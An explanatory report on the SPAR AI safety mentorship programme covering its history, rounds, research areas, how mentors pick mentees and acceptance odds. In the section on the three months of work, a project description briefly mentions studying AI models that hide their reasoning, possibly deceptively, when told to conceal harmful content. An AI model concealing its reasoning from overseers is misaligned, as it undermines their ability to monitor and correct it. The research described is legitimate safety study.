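# How SPAR works: projects, mentor matching and research areas in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research

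## What SPAR is, who runs it and how a round unfolds

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time, remote programme in which people new to research spend about three months working on risks from advanced artificial intelligence, supervised by a mentor already in the field. Each mentor proposes a project and chooses the mentees who will work on it. Mentees range from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. SPAR runs in rounds, lately two a year. The Spring 2026 round opened with a call for mentors in November 2025, and its research period ended in May 2026. Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for work in AI safety and policy, has run SPAR since the Spring 2025 round.

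Most projects fall under technical AI safety or AI governance. Technical AI safety is research into making AI systems do what people intend and noticing when they don't. Alignment is the part of that research that deals with a system's goals. AI governance covers the laws, international agreements and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. SPAR calls it AI policy and defines it as "Governing the development of transformative AI", where transformative means powerful enough to reshape society and the economy. SPAR has long included projects outside alignment, and it added biosecurity with the Spring 2026 round.

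SPAR relies on mentees helping mentors with their projects in return for supervised research experience. Mentees can find out whether research suits them without giving up a job or degree. When SPAR announced the Spring 2025 round, it said mentors would get more research done and practise leading a team, and both sides would end up with finished work to show future employers. Money has played little part. Kairos' 2026 *Head of SPAR* job advert mentions stipends for mentors and mentees only among ideas for the new head to consider. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* classed mentoring in the Fall 2026 round as volunteer work, though mentors could apply for funds to cover research expenses.

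SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week. A mentor with four mentees who each work ten hours a week gets forty hours of work for at most ten hours of supervision. Whether that work is useful depends on who the mentees are, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* makes clear that mentors choose them.

### From student groups to Kairos

Student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford founded SPAR as an intercollegiate programme, first called the Supervised Program *on* Alignment Research. They wanted to match students anywhere in the world with advisors, who would be senior graduate students, faculty or professionals with AI safety work for them to do. When SPAR opened its second wave, it reported that the first had 18 projects, most of them in alignment, and asked for more governance and engineering proposals.

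SPAR explained on an early programme page that it used waves because Berkeley and Georgia Tech teach in semesters and Stanford in quarters, so students became free at different times. The waves were meant to help with coordination, but the organisers set no strict windows for proposals or applications and read both as they came in.

That second call for applications mentions "this fall" without a year, but the year was almost certainly 2023. The early programme page has a calendar for a following round that ran from December to May. SPAR's *Information on being a mentor* lists the last deadlines of a spring round next to a summer round starting on 14 June, the day Summer 2024 began. Counting back from that date puts the first wave in autumn 2023.

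The student groups ran SPAR only briefly. By May 2024, when *Announcing SPAR Summer 2024!* (Lauren M, 2024) invited applications, a small team outside the universities was running the programme and reaching out to people who were no longer students.

The next organisation to run SPAR was Kairos, founded in mid-2024. It announced that it was taking over SPAR, then on its fifth iteration, and the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which mentors the organisers of university AI safety groups. Agustín Covarrubias posted the announcement on 25 October 2024, according to the listing in the EA Forum's *Research training programs*. On 5 November, agucova (2024) confirmed in *Apply to be a mentor in SPAR!* that Kairos would run SPAR starting with Spring 2025.

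Kairos wanted to take over SPAR because it thought that building infrastructure for AI safety talent, meaning the programmes through which people enter the field, was among the most promising ways to help the field grow. It also thought it should work on the parts of this infrastructure that others neglected. The announcement doesn't include the earlier team's reasons for handing SPAR over.

For most of its history, Kairos favoured programmes that cost little for each extra participant, and SPAR is one of these because mentors do the supervising. In January 2026, weeks before the start of SPAR's largest round to that point, Kairos had a team of three and SPAR was only one of its programmes. Kairos (2026) has since announced $50 million over two years from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and reported a team of 12 with a target of 18 by the end of 2026. It has hired a new lead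 for SPAR, plans to add research managers to support less experienced mentors, and no longer wants to hold down variable costs such as computing.

The case for spending more rests partly on how soon participants have an impact after training. Kairos initially worried that investing in beginners would achieve nothing if very powerful AI arrived soon. At the time, it estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years to have an impact, and it now estimates five to nine months. For SPAR, that estimate covers roughly the top tenth of participants, as judged by Kairos, so an ordinary mentee can learn little from it. Kairos also found that around 80 people from its programmes had gone on to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, but it did not say how many came from SPAR.

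### The calendar of a round

Spring 2026 shows the full sequence, which SPAR published on its home page:

- 5 November to 5 December 2025: researchers apply to be mentors.
- 15 December: SPAR tells the applicants which of them it has accepted as mentors.
- 17 December to 14 January: the projects are open to would-be mentees, who apply to the ones they want. Mentors read applications as they arrive (rolling review) and popular projects fill up fast, so SPAR advised people to apply early.
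- 2 to 6 February: applicants learn whether a mentor has taken them.
- 16 February to 16 May: the teams do their research. The period culminates in Demo Day, an online event where they present it.
- After 16 May: teams that want to carry on may do so.

The round took a little over 27 weeks from the first day of mentor applications to the last day of research, and research took up fewer than half of those weeks. A mentor with a project ready in early November waited more than three months for anyone to start on it, and a mentee who applied on the first possible day waited two months. In Fall 2025, some projects avoided part of this delay by starting before the official date. SPAR called these projects "off-cycle", and their mentors concentrated on applications that arrived in the first two weeks.

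Other rounds followed the same order with somewhat different gaps. For Fall 2025, SPAR closed mentor applications on 20 July, took mentee applications from 27 July to 20 August and began research on 15 September. For Spring 2025, it closed mentor applications on 25 November, took mentee applications from 15 December to 8 January and began research on 10 February. In both spring rounds, research began nearly five weeks after the mentee deadline. Summer 2024 had a shorter schedule, with mentor applications due on 10 May, mentee applications due on 24 May and research starting three weeks later, on 14 June.

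The "three months" figure is approximate. The research periods with published dates last 13 or 14 weeks, and when students ran SPAR, three months was a minimum that teams could exceed.

### How large the rounds have been

SPAR has grown in every round for which there are comparable counts. It listed 46 projects for Spring 2025 and advertised more than 80 for Fall 2025. It expected to take over 200 mentees that fall, and Kairos later reported a total of 309 in 55 countries. In the table below, weeks are rounded to the nearest whole number, and a dash means no figure was found.

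| Round | Research period | Weeks | Projects | Mentees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023, first wave | – | – | 18 | – | SPAR |
| Summer 2024 | 14 June to 10 September 2024 | 13 | – | – | SPAR |
| Spring 2025 | 10 February to 17 May 2025 | 14 | 46 | – | SPAR |
| Fall 2025 | 15 September to 20 December 2025 | 14 | 80 | 309 | SPAR, Kairos |
| Spring 2026 | 16 February to 16 May 2026 | 13 | 130+ | 400+ | SPAR, Kairos |
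| Fall 2026 | – | – | – | "well over 500" expected | Kairos |

The mentee figure for Spring 2026 is uncertain because it comes from the Head of SPAR advert, where Kairos described a typical round without naming one. Kairos gave figures of more than 400 mentees, more than 130 mentors and more than 2,000 applicants, which fit Spring 2026 and are too high for Fall 2025.

SPAR called Spring 2026 about 50% larger than Fall 2025, but an increase from 80 projects to 130 is more than 60%. SPAR can't have been counting mentees, because it published the claim in December, before mentors had chosen them. Rounding is the most likely explanation. SPAR had advertised "80+" projects for Fall 2025, and if the actual number was 87, 130 would be an increase of almost exactly 50%. However, Kairos later gave the number as 80, without the plus sign. SPAR may instead have been comparing the number of mentors,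 which can differ from the number of projects.

The number of mentees seems to have grown more slowly than the number of projects. Fall 2025 had nearly four mentees per project, while Spring 2026 had about three if it had only a few more than 400 mentees. The Spring 2026 counts of mentees and projects are both lower bounds, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that SPAR grew that spring by adding mentors rather than by enlarging their teams.

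In January 2026 Kairos told applicants that Spring 2026 was probably their only chance until the fall, and the next round did come in Fall 2026. Its mentor deadline was 17 July, three days earlier in the year than for Fall 2025. If SPAR kept to the same spacing, the research period would run from roughly mid-September to mid-December. Kairos counted 6,000 applications, two and a half times the 2,400 in the previous round six months before, while the number of mentees was set to grow by perhaps a quarter or somewhat more. Kairos noted that people often said recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, had caught their interest. It judged many of the additional applications to be weaker, though the number of strong ones had also risen, more slowly.

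Kairos also wrote that SPAR had grown fivefold since Kairos took it over. If that refers to the number of mentees, Spring 2025 must have had around a hundred, or a little over two for each of its 46 projects.

No dates or figures for a 2027 round were found. The last two spring rounds opened to mentees in mid-December, so a Spring 2027 round on the same pattern would open in December 2026. The pattern may not last, because Kairos has left the new head of SPAR to decide whether to make changes, including adding a third round each year.

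## How projects are proposed and which research areas they cover

Researchers propose the topics that mentees can work on in each round, and SPAR chooses which proposals to accept.

### Who can be a mentor

For Spring 2026, SPAR typically accepted mentors who were at least as experienced in AI safety or biosecurity research as a late PhD student or a scholar in MATS, a selective, full-time, paid AI safety research programme. Mentors could therefore qualify without a doctorate or a job at a well-known organisation. Eight of the projects listed that round had mentors who gave "Independent" as their only affiliation.

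Mentors who were senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty or professionals at a lab could propose any project within SPAR's focus areas. Junior graduate students and MATS scholars had to stay close to their existing research. This restriction makes sense, since the mentor may be the only person on the team who knows the subject. Anyone else needed credentials that made it very clear they could lead the project, and SPAR accepted undergraduates as mentors only in exceptional circumstances.

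SPAR's rules on who could lead a project used to be looser. In 2024, SPAR expected graduate students, academics and industry staff in computing to lead technical projects, and social scientists and policy researchers to lead governance ones. But it would consider a proposal from anyone "legibly qualified" to lead the project. In early 2025, SPAR still presented mentoring as a chance for more junior people to "try their fit for leading research".

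SPAR said that it had not changed its admission bar for mentors in Spring 2026, although the round was much larger than Fall 2025. This is hard to check from outside because SPAR doesn't seem to publish how many would-be mentors it turns down. A new research area at least partly explains how SPAR could have grown without lowering the bar. It started accepting biosecurity projects that round, which made a new group of researchers eligible, and these projects account for 13 of the fifty or so additional ones.

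### What a proposal has to show

Under SPAR's published criteria for proposals, a project has to fit into three months, with each mentee working 5 to 20 hours a week and a team no larger than the mentor is comfortable supervising. Over a 13-week round, each mentee works 65 to 260 hours, or about one and a half to six and a half weeks of full-time work. A mentor whose mentees are at the lower end has to find a question they can make progress on in so little time.

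The proposal also needs a "clear theory of change for mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI". A theory of change explains how the work, if it succeeds, would lead to the result the researcher wants. For example, Aidan O'Gara of Oxford University proposed a study of where the world's AI chips are. He reasoned that countries can't verify that others are keeping to an agreement on AI unless they know where the chips are, so it is worth finding out how well anyone can currently locate them.

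Finally, the project has to be about technical AI safety, AI policy and governance, AI strategy, AI security or biosecurity. SPAR was broader in its call for mentors, where it invited any project related to making sure that transformative AI goes well, including work on gradual disempowerment and AI welfare. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles in the economy and government. AI welfare is about whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral concern.

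The call and the published criteria aren't quite consistent, because a project on AI welfare could help transformative AI go well without making any catastrophe less likely. SPAR seems to have followed the broader of the two. Its Spring 2026 list included a benchmark of how AI models reason about animal welfare and a study of whether UK students were turning away from subjects such as law because of AI. The mentors may have explained the connection to catastrophic risk in their full proposals, but it isn't obvious from the short public summaries.

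Under SPAR's rule for biosecurity, a project doesn't have to focus on AI, but its theory of change has to include the possibility of preventing or mitigating biological attacks that AI makes easier, alongside any other threats it addresses. James Montavon of Blueprint Biosecurity could therefore offer a project on incentives for better indoor air quality. His summary doesn't mention AI, but cleaner air would slow an airborne pandemic whether it came from nature, an accident or an attacker helped by an AI model. SPAR typically rejects projects that involve laboratory work because everyone works remotely, so biosecurity mentees do policy research, computational work or outreach. Dan Greene of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, for instance, wanted mentees to build relationships with scientists, policymakers and civil society groups concerned with mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made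 of mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

### From proposal to listing

For Spring 2026, SPAR's call for applications listed a mentor deadline of 30 November, but the calendar on its home page listed 5 December. The projects went online on 17 December, 17 or 12 days after the deadline. SPAR may have started reading proposals earlier, but the review can't have been long.

In 2024, SPAR hardly reviewed proposals. It told mentors that there was no application process and that it would host and promote every proposal by default. If a project didn't meet the guidelines, for example because it didn't address catastrophic risk from AI, the organisers would contact the mentor privately. For an earlier round, proposals were due by 22 January, but the organisers wrote in SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* that they might still accept late ones, though they might not advertise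 them as widely.

Under the old system, applicants had to judge for themselves whether a mentor could lead a project. SPAR now does part of that vetting, which means it may turn away a good mentor whose experience is hard to recognise on paper.

Each project on the Spring 2026 list has a title, its mentors' names and affiliations, a summary and one or more research-area tags. SPAR also uses keywords for skills, such as "PyTorch" (a machine-learning library) or "law", and advises applicants to look for the ones that match their experience.

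Some proposals are much more specific than others. Georg Lange, an independent researcher, proposed the next step of an earlier SPAR project. His previous team had built AI agents that explain individual features inside a language model, and the new team would build agents that explain whole circuits of features. Tianyi Alex Qiu and Zhonghao He proposed forty candidate ideas about how AI affects people's beliefs and reasoning. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offered three projects of his own and a fourth listing for mentees' own ideas, provided they were highly relevant to his team's work on technical governance.

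### Mentors can still say no to everyone

Mentors aren't committed to running a project SPAR has listed until they accept someone. SPAR lets them decide what to ask applicants and how many to accept, and says there is "no commitment to take on any mentees if none are a good fit".

This probably increases the supply of projects. Researchers who are short of time can write a proposal, let SPAR promote it, and see who applies before committing several hours a week. They can also offer more projects than they have time for. Charles Martinet, who listed affiliations with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the French Center for AI Safety, was the mentor for six Spring 2026 projects. If each needed even two hours a week, all six would take twelve, more than the ten-hour maximum SPAR suggests. Listing six makes more sense if he expected to run only those that attracted the right people.

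A listed project may never start, because the mentor doesn't find a full team or changes their mind, so even an excellent applicant may not get a place on it. How often this happens is unclear. Any count of SPAR's projects, including the counts by research area below, covers the projects mentors offered, some of which may never have started.

### Four projects and their tags

The tags are easiest to understand from examples. These four are all from the Spring 2026 list that SPAR published.

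**"Benchmarking In-Context Intent Inference"** is tagged only "Alignment". Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT wanted a team to build a test of how well AI models infer what a user wants over the course of a conversation, with human performance for comparison. The test would cover whether a model identifies the user's likely intentions, whether it detects when they change, and how its actions compare with what it has inferred. This is relevant to alignment because a system that misreads what people want can't reliably do it.

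**"Assessing the Global AI Hardware Supply"** is O'Gara's study of where AI chips are located. It is tagged "International governance" and "Compute governance", the second of which covers attempts to steer AI through the hardware it runs on. A mentee would estimate the supply of hardware to answer a diplomatic question.

"Regulatory analogues for an outside view on synthesis screening" has the tags "Biosecurity" and "National policy". Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and Janika Schmitt of Sentinel Bio wanted to know whether such screening is likely to succeed. Her mentees would look at three to five older control systems, such as those for explosives or the chemicals used to make drugs. Gary Abel of Fourth Eon Bio also proposed a project on screening, to test whether AI models trained on biological data could improve it by predicting what a protein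 does. His project has only the "Biosecurity" tag.

"Should We Give AIs a Wallet?" has the tags "Economics of AI", "AI welfare", "Societal impacts" and "National policy". Larissa Schiavo, Toni Sims and Jeff Sebo planned a paper on whether AI systems should have economic rights and, if so, how. It would look at systems that already have some control over money, consider the arguments for and against, and suggest ways to govern them.

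All the projects are on one list and, as the last two examples suggest, the areas aren't separate tracks. People apply to individual projects rather than to an area, and each mentor chooses from the people who applied to theirs. No area has a fixed number of places. The tags mainly help applicants find what they are looking for.

The tags are not always reliable. One project to rebuild language models from specialised parts that are easier to understand is tagged "Economics of AI", though its summary contains no economics. The list has nearly thirty tags, and 99 of the 137 projects have at least two.

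### The split in Spring 2026

SPAR gave project counts for seven areas when it opened the round to mentees. The percentages here are based on the final list of 137 projects.

| Area | Projects | Share of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, evaluations and control | about 58 | 42% |
| Policy and governance | about 45 | 33% |
| Security | about 21 | 15% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 18 | 13% |
| Biosecurity | 11 | 8% |
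| Philosophy of AI | 7 | 5% |
| AI welfare | 6 | 4% |

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Control means preventing a model from causing harm even if its goals turn out to be bad. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, and Rick Goldstein offered a project that does this for networks with one layer. Security includes protecting AI models from theft and spying. In one project, Gabriel Kulp wanted to find out whether radio signals, power use or sound from a chip could reveal what a model was writing. In philosophy of AI, Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research proposed the question of whether models identify with their weights (the numbers that training produces) or with the conversation they are having.

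The seven figures add up to 166, or 121% of the projects, because SPAR counted some projects in more than one area. About a third of the projects involved policy or governance and 42% involved alignment, evaluations and control, but some may have involved both, so more than a quarter may have been about something else. Seven of the 13 projects with the "Biosecurity" tag also have a governance tag, and all six AI welfare projects have at least one other tag.

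The announcement's figures are also slightly out of date. The final list has slightly more projects tagged biosecurity (13), mechanistic interpretability (19) and philosophy of AI (eight), while AI welfare still has six. Mentors or SPAR probably added a few projects or tags later. The differences change the percentages by about a point.

A bigger limitation is that the shares count projects rather than mentees. A project with six mentees counts the same as one with none, so alignment, evaluations and control could have had well over or well under 42% of the mentees. The shares also can't be used to tell which areas SPAR considers most important, because they depend on who applied to be a mentor as well as on whom SPAR accepted, and SPAR hasn't published the proposals it rejected.

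For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Pranjal Garg collected projects and mentor "streams" from the public lists of SPAR, MATS, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. He labelled each one by research theme to see which areas the field is training new researchers in. Each programme has its own categories, so using one set of labels makes the programmes easier to compare. But the lists only show what mentors offered, and one SPAR project may involve far less work than one stream at a full-time programme like MATS.

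### How the mix has changed

SPAR began with mostly alignment projects, and for Summer 2024 it listed technical and governance projects separately. That division would be awkward now because some projects, such as O'Gara's, need both technical and political knowledge.

In Fall 2025, SPAR reported that it had substantially increased the share of policy projects, to over 30 out of more than 80, or somewhat over a third. In Spring 2026 there were about 45 policy projects, but the total number of projects had grown at least as fast, and policy's share was 33%. Its share therefore seems to have stayed about the same, assuming that SPAR meant roughly the same thing by "policy" in both rounds. In Spring 2026 it included AI strategy, a loose category in which one project analysed surveys of AI researchers and another looked at the safety of AI agents that keep learning while in use.

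Biosecurity, the newest research area, appears to have remained in the program for Fall 2026. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Mentor a SPAR Fall 2026 Research Project* was labeled both "Biosecurity & pandemic preparedness" and "AI safety & policy". This is weak evidence, because the board's call for mentees that summer, *SPAR Mentee*, was labeled only "AI safety & policy". No breakdown of the Fall 2026 projects by area was found, and the latest available is for Spring 2026.

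## How mentees apply and how mentors choose them

People apply to individual projects, so their chances of getting into SPAR depend heavily on which projects they choose and who else applies.

### Who can apply and what mentors look for

Anyone from an undergraduate to a mid-career professional can apply. According to SPAR, mentors of technical projects often want a background in a subject such as machine learning, cybersecurity, mathematics or biology, and policy mentors look for knowledge of a field such as law, economics or international relations. On its advice page, SPAR says that technical mentors typically want strong coding skills and a sense of how AI models behave, while policy mentors value good writing. Other strengths, such as philosophy or fluency in several languages, can also help.

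SPAR doesn't require research experience, and many mentees have none. In *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety*, an organiser of UCLA's student AI safety group describes going from never having trained a model to taking part in SPAR within six months. But SPAR calls previous research "always advantageous", and a beginner may compete with people who have published papers.

SPAR encouraged people to apply for Spring 2026 even if they didn't meet every requirement on a project's listing, because many past mentees hadn't. But it also warns on its advice page that brilliant applicants may not be accepted because their skills don't match the project. Both can be true if a mentor needs only one or two of the listed skills, but applicants then have to guess which ones.

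SPAR recommends that people who want to do technical work replicate published papers and complete the curriculum of ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers. Many mentors assume, openly or not, that applicants know the ARENA material, according to *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026), a guide on the discussion site LessWrong. ARENA's lessons on neural networks are free online, so people can study them without a place on the course. SPAR tells policy applicants to build up writing samples, for example by choosing an AI policy topic for a class paper or starting a blog.

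### One application from start to finish

The fullest first-hand account of applying is yeedrag's blog post *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), which covers SPAR's Fall 2025 round and several other programmes. The blogger was a stronger applicant than many beginners, with a summer internship attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses and a first-author conference paper outside AI safety.

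Applicants start by browsing the project list. Garg, who has applied to AI safety programmes mostly without success, says applying mainly means reading "project after project". Reading the 137 summaries on the Spring 2026 list would take about four and a half hours at two minutes each, so most people probably narrow the list with its tags and keywords.

The application has general questions, plus any questions each mentor adds. In 2025, SPAR let people select several projects in one application. For the general questions, SPAR advises applicants to name the tools, models and papers they have worked with, because mentors learn very little from a phrase like "ML experience".

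The project questions can take much longer. Three of the five projects yeedrag applied to had them, and each question needed a short essay. If a mentor asks applicants to propose an experiment, SPAR suggests explaining why it is worth doing, what data it should produce, how to interpret the data and what the results would add to AI safety. A mentor can learn more from these answers than from a CV, particularly about someone who has never done research.

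Applications then go to the mentors, most of whom start reading before the deadline. Interested mentors may ask for an interview. yeedrag had two, each about half an hour long, both about the project and the written answers. Including the eight hours spent on five applications, the whole process took nine hours. SPAR didn't ask for references. By comparison, yeedrag spent 22 hours applying to MATS, which required two references, a coding test and, for this applicant, a three-hour research assignment.

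At first, yeedrag was rejected from all five projects. Both mentors who had held interviews then got in touch to ask whether yeedrag had got in, and were surprised by the answer. There had apparently been a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag joined the round after a conversation with Kairos. The post doesn't explain what had gone wrong, but it does show that a mentor's choice had to reach SPAR in some form before it counted, and that it could fail to get there. An applicant whose mentors hadn't followed up might never have found out about the mistake.

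### Each mentor runs a separate selection

SPAR tells mentors that they make "all the decisions here", including which questions to ask on the form and whom, if anyone, to accept. SPAR promotes the projects, does the administrative work and advises mentors on handling applications.

The 2025 instructions are the most detailed. Early in the application period, SPAR sent each mentor a link to a view of their applicants in Airtable, an online database. Mentors could interview and select people at any time during that period. By default, mentors wrote to candidates about interviews and acceptances, but SPAR would send the messages if asked. It also offered screening help to mentors who needed it.

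Some mentors surely did, since the most popular project in Fall 2025 received 249 applications. Reading each for five minutes would take almost 21 hours, more than two weeks' work for a mentor at the maximum of ten hours a week. SPAR's role in screening may have grown since then. Kairos wrote in 2026 that the surge of interest had forced it to get better at automating large parts of its screening, but it was describing its programmes in general and did not explain what software does for SPAR. If software now filters applications before mentors see them, mentors have somewhat less control than the rule suggests.

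Each SPAR project has its own selection process, and these don't all happen at the same time. This differs from a central match like the one that assigns new doctors to American hospitals, where applicants and hospitals rank each other and an algorithm uses the rankings to assign everyone at once.

SPAR therefore has no common standard for mentees. Someone rejected by five mentors may be better qualified than someone accepted to a project with few applicants. Employers can't infer much from SPAR on a CV unless they know the project.

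Early applicants also have an advantage. If a mentor has four places and fills three in the first fortnight, later applicants compete for the last one. In a central match, an application on the final day would count as much as one on the first. SPAR hasn't published acceptance rates by date, so it's hard to tell how large the advantage is, or whether it's worth rushing an application.

Mentors can choose their own team and are free to accept nobody, which probably helps SPAR recruit them. They are also in the best position to judge whether an applicant can do the work, because the skills needed can range from fine-tuning models to economics, depending on the project.

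Applicants also benefit because they know what they would be working on. yeedrag compares SPAR with two programmes where applicants find this out later. MARS, another part-time programme, screens people before they apply to particular projects, and yeedrag passed the first stage but found none of the projects interesting. LASR Labs, in London, accepts people and forms teams before matching them with a project, which yeedrag considers risky for anyone with a clear research interest.

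### When several mentors want the same person

SPAR doesn't seem to have published a rule for applicants who receive more than one offer. Its closest guidance is from 2025, when it advised mentees to be ready to interview for a project, or accept one, at short notice. It had no official limit on how many projects a mentee could take, so someone with two offers could accept both if they had the time.

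The decision is harder when offers arrive at different times. An applicant's third-choice mentor might offer a place and want an answer within days, before the first-choice mentor has started interviewing. The applicant then has to accept or risk ending up without a place. SPAR scheduled its Spring 2026 decisions for a single week in February, which would make this less common if mentors held their offers until then. SPAR's published material doesn't make clear whether they had to.

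### Crowded projects and quiet ones

In Fall 2025, the most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five. Projects took about four mentees on average that round. If both of these projects took four, the most popular accepted 1.6% of its applicants and the least popular accepted four of its five.

SPAR attributes much of the crowding to well-known mentors and prestigious organisations. It tells people to apply to those projects if they are excited about them but to have other options, and argues that any project offers valuable experience. yeedrag likewise recommends about five applications, not all to famous mentors. A famous mentor's recommendation may well be worth more than a lesser-known mentor's, so applying to a crowded project can be reasonable if the applicant has other options.

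SPAR puts a "Fewer applications" badge on projects with few applicants, which people can use as a filter. The badge becomes less useful as more people filter by it, because they all find the same projects, and SPAR warns that the places can then fill up fast. The badge also doesn't show why a project has so few applications. The mentor may be new and unknown, which improves an applicant's chances, or the work may need an unusual skill, in which case someone without that skill is unlikely to get in however few people apply.

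### The odds for people who apply to more projects

SPAR encourages people to send as many applications as they have time and energy for, and cites acceptance rates from Fall 2025 to support this. Among people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got into at least one. The rate was 20% for those who applied to three to five and 33% for six to ten.

Acceptance rates rise with the number of applications, but more slowly than they would if every application had the same independent chance of success. If each application succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* applications succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. SPAR gives ranges for *n*, so the table uses a typical value for each group. It shows the *p* that would produce each group's acceptance rate, and the rate each group would have had with the first group's *p*.

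| Applications sent | Value used for *n* | Actual acceptance rate | Implied chance per application | Rate if every application had an 8.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1.5 | 13% | 8.9% | 13% |
| 3–5 | 4 | 20% | 5.4% | 31% |
| 6–10 | 8 | 33% | 4.9% | 52% |

People who sent more applications did better overall, but each of their applications seems to have been less likely to succeed. Some of this apparent drop comes from the choice of *n*. If everyone sent two applications in the first group, three in the second and six in the third, each application's implied chance of success would be almost the same across the groups, at 6.7%, 7.2% and 6.5%. That would be an odd coincidence, though, so the drop is probably real.

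The most likely reason is that mentors' decisions aren't independent. They read about the same person and value many of the same things, so someone who fails to impress one mentor is less likely to impress the next. If 15% of applicants had a 50% chance with any mentor and the rest had a 2.5% chance, the formula would give overall acceptance rates of 13%, 22% and 31% for the same values of *n*, very close to SPAR's figures. Other mixtures would fit as well, but this one shows that the pattern could arise even if people who applied to many projects were as strong and as careful as the others. In this example, a strong applicant is nearly certain to get in after four applications and has little reason to send eight. For everyone else, each additional application raises the overall chance by about two percentage points.

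People who send more applications may also rush their answers, since someone with eight hours can spend two hours on each of four applications but only one on each of eight. Rolling review could also matter, because someone whose first application succeeds quickly may not send more. That would put some of the most successful applicants in the group that sent the fewest applications each and make its odds per application look better.

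Sending eight applications instead of one or two won't necessarily raise a person's chance of getting in from 13% to 33%, because the people who sent six to ten were probably different from the start. They may have been keener, had more free time or had skills that suited more projects, and any of these could have helped them get in. Measuring how much the extra applications helped would require an experiment, such as encouraging a random half of applicants to apply to more projects. SPAR's advice is still reasonable without one, because an additional application gives another mentor the chance to say yes and does little harm unless it takes time away from a stronger application.

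### How selective SPAR is overall

SPAR hasn't published an overall acceptance rate for Fall 2025. yeedrag puts it at around 18% without giving a source. That is plausible because it falls within the range of the three published rates. Combined with Kairos's count of 309 mentees, it would imply about 1,700 applicants.

*Roadmap through AI safety programs* has helped to spread a similar figure. It first gives the chance of getting into SPAR in Fall 2025 as about 20% for people who applied to three to five projects, citing SPAR's advice page. A few paragraphs later, it gives SPAR's acceptance rate as about 20% without that condition. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, cited the *Roadmap* for a rate "closer to 20%" at part-time remote programmes in general. The *Roadmap* doesn't support that, since it describes the four other part-time programmes it lists as more selective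 than SPAR.

The figure is probably out of date even for SPAR. Kairos reported 2,400 applications for Spring 2026 and 6,000 for Fall 2026, almost certainly counting people rather than applications to projects, though it didn't specify. If the 2,400 had been project applications, Spring 2026 would have had only about 18 per project, and mentors would have accepted one in six, a much higher share than in Fall 2025. The figure of more than 2,000 applicants in the Head of SPAR advert also suggests that Kairos was counting people.

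On that reading, about 17% of applicants got into SPAR in Spring 2026, assuming 400 mentees. For Fall 2026, the rate would be roughly 8 to 10% if the final number of mentees was between 500 and 600. Full-time, paid fellowships accept an estimated 3 to 10% of applicants, according to the *Roadmap*, so SPAR may now be about as hard to get into as the least selective of them. A good applicant's chances probably fell by less than the overall acceptance rate did, because Kairos judged many of the additional applications to be weak.

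The much lower count of 1,500 applications is for the Generator Residency, another Kairos programme, not for SPAR. Ochotnicka had repeated a rumour on the EA Forum that 6,000 people applied to the residency. A forum user who posts SPAR's announcements wrote, very likely in reply, that the correct number was 1,500. The rumoured figure coincidentally matches SPAR's total for Fall 2026.

### Advice on rejection

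SPAR tells unsuccessful applicants that rejection isn't a judgement on their potential. Mentors often have more strong applicants than places, so the last person accepted may differ little from the first one rejected. Reapplying also gives people a fresh chance with a different set of mentors. SPAR says some people need to improve their skills before they reapply, but thinks many just need to try again.

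This advice is kind, and the Fall 2025 account partly supports it. Three of the five mentors yeedrag applied to didn't ask for an interview, but the blogger later received offers from two full-time fellowships, Astra and ERA. However, the advice doesn't help applicants tell whether they narrowly missed a place or were never close. Someone who narrowly missed should apply again, perhaps to more projects, while someone who was never close would do better to spend the time on ARENA or a writing sample.

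Rejection can also drive people out of the field. In *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety*, the UCLA organiser recalls a friend who spent over two hours applying to the student group's introductory course, was turned down and went into ordinary machine-learning engineering. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons*, which draws on letters from 26 organisations, recommends individual feedback where an organisation has the capacity and urges programmes to at least suggest next steps. SPAR's advice page does this, but individual feedback would be much harder to provide. If SPAR turned down about 5,400 people in Fall 2026, ten minutes for each would take 900 hours, and the mentors who made the decisions would have to supply the reasons.

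## What the three months of work involve

In Spring 2026, SPAR projects typically took 5 to 20 hours a week for mentees and 2 to 10 for mentors. The work varied by project. Wen Xing, a SPAR mentor, wanted to know whether AI models that hide their reasoning are being deceptive or just following instructions. The team would tell models to hide something, harmless in some cases and harmful in others, and compare how often they complied. Katherine Stansifer of SecureBio wanted a working prototype that finds virus-like sequences in genetic data. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered desk research on how governments could use evidence about who had engineered an organism.

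### Fitting the hours around a job or degree

Someone with a 40-hour job could fit ten hours of SPAR work a week into two evenings and a Saturday, but twenty would mean working 60 hours a week for three months. Students with few classes can manage that more easily. Larkin lists MATS as lasting 12 weeks, which at 40 hours a week would total 480 hours, compared with 65 to 260 for a SPAR mentee.

The weekly hours have gone up somewhat since 2024. SPAR (2024) gave an average of 5 to 15 hours for mentees and required only one hour from mentors, who could act as consultants and let the students manage the project. For Spring 2025, SPAR (2025) gave typical ranges of 5 to 20 hours for mentees and 2 to 10 for mentors, though it gave "4 to 20+" on its page for mentees. The increase for mentees may be smaller than it looks, because the 2024 figure was an average and some mentees presumably worked more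 than 15 hours.

A January 2026 copy of SPAR's home page lists 5 to 40 hours a week, which would make the part-time programme full-time for some mentees. This conflicts with the previous month's announcement, so 5 to 20 hours is the better-supported figure.

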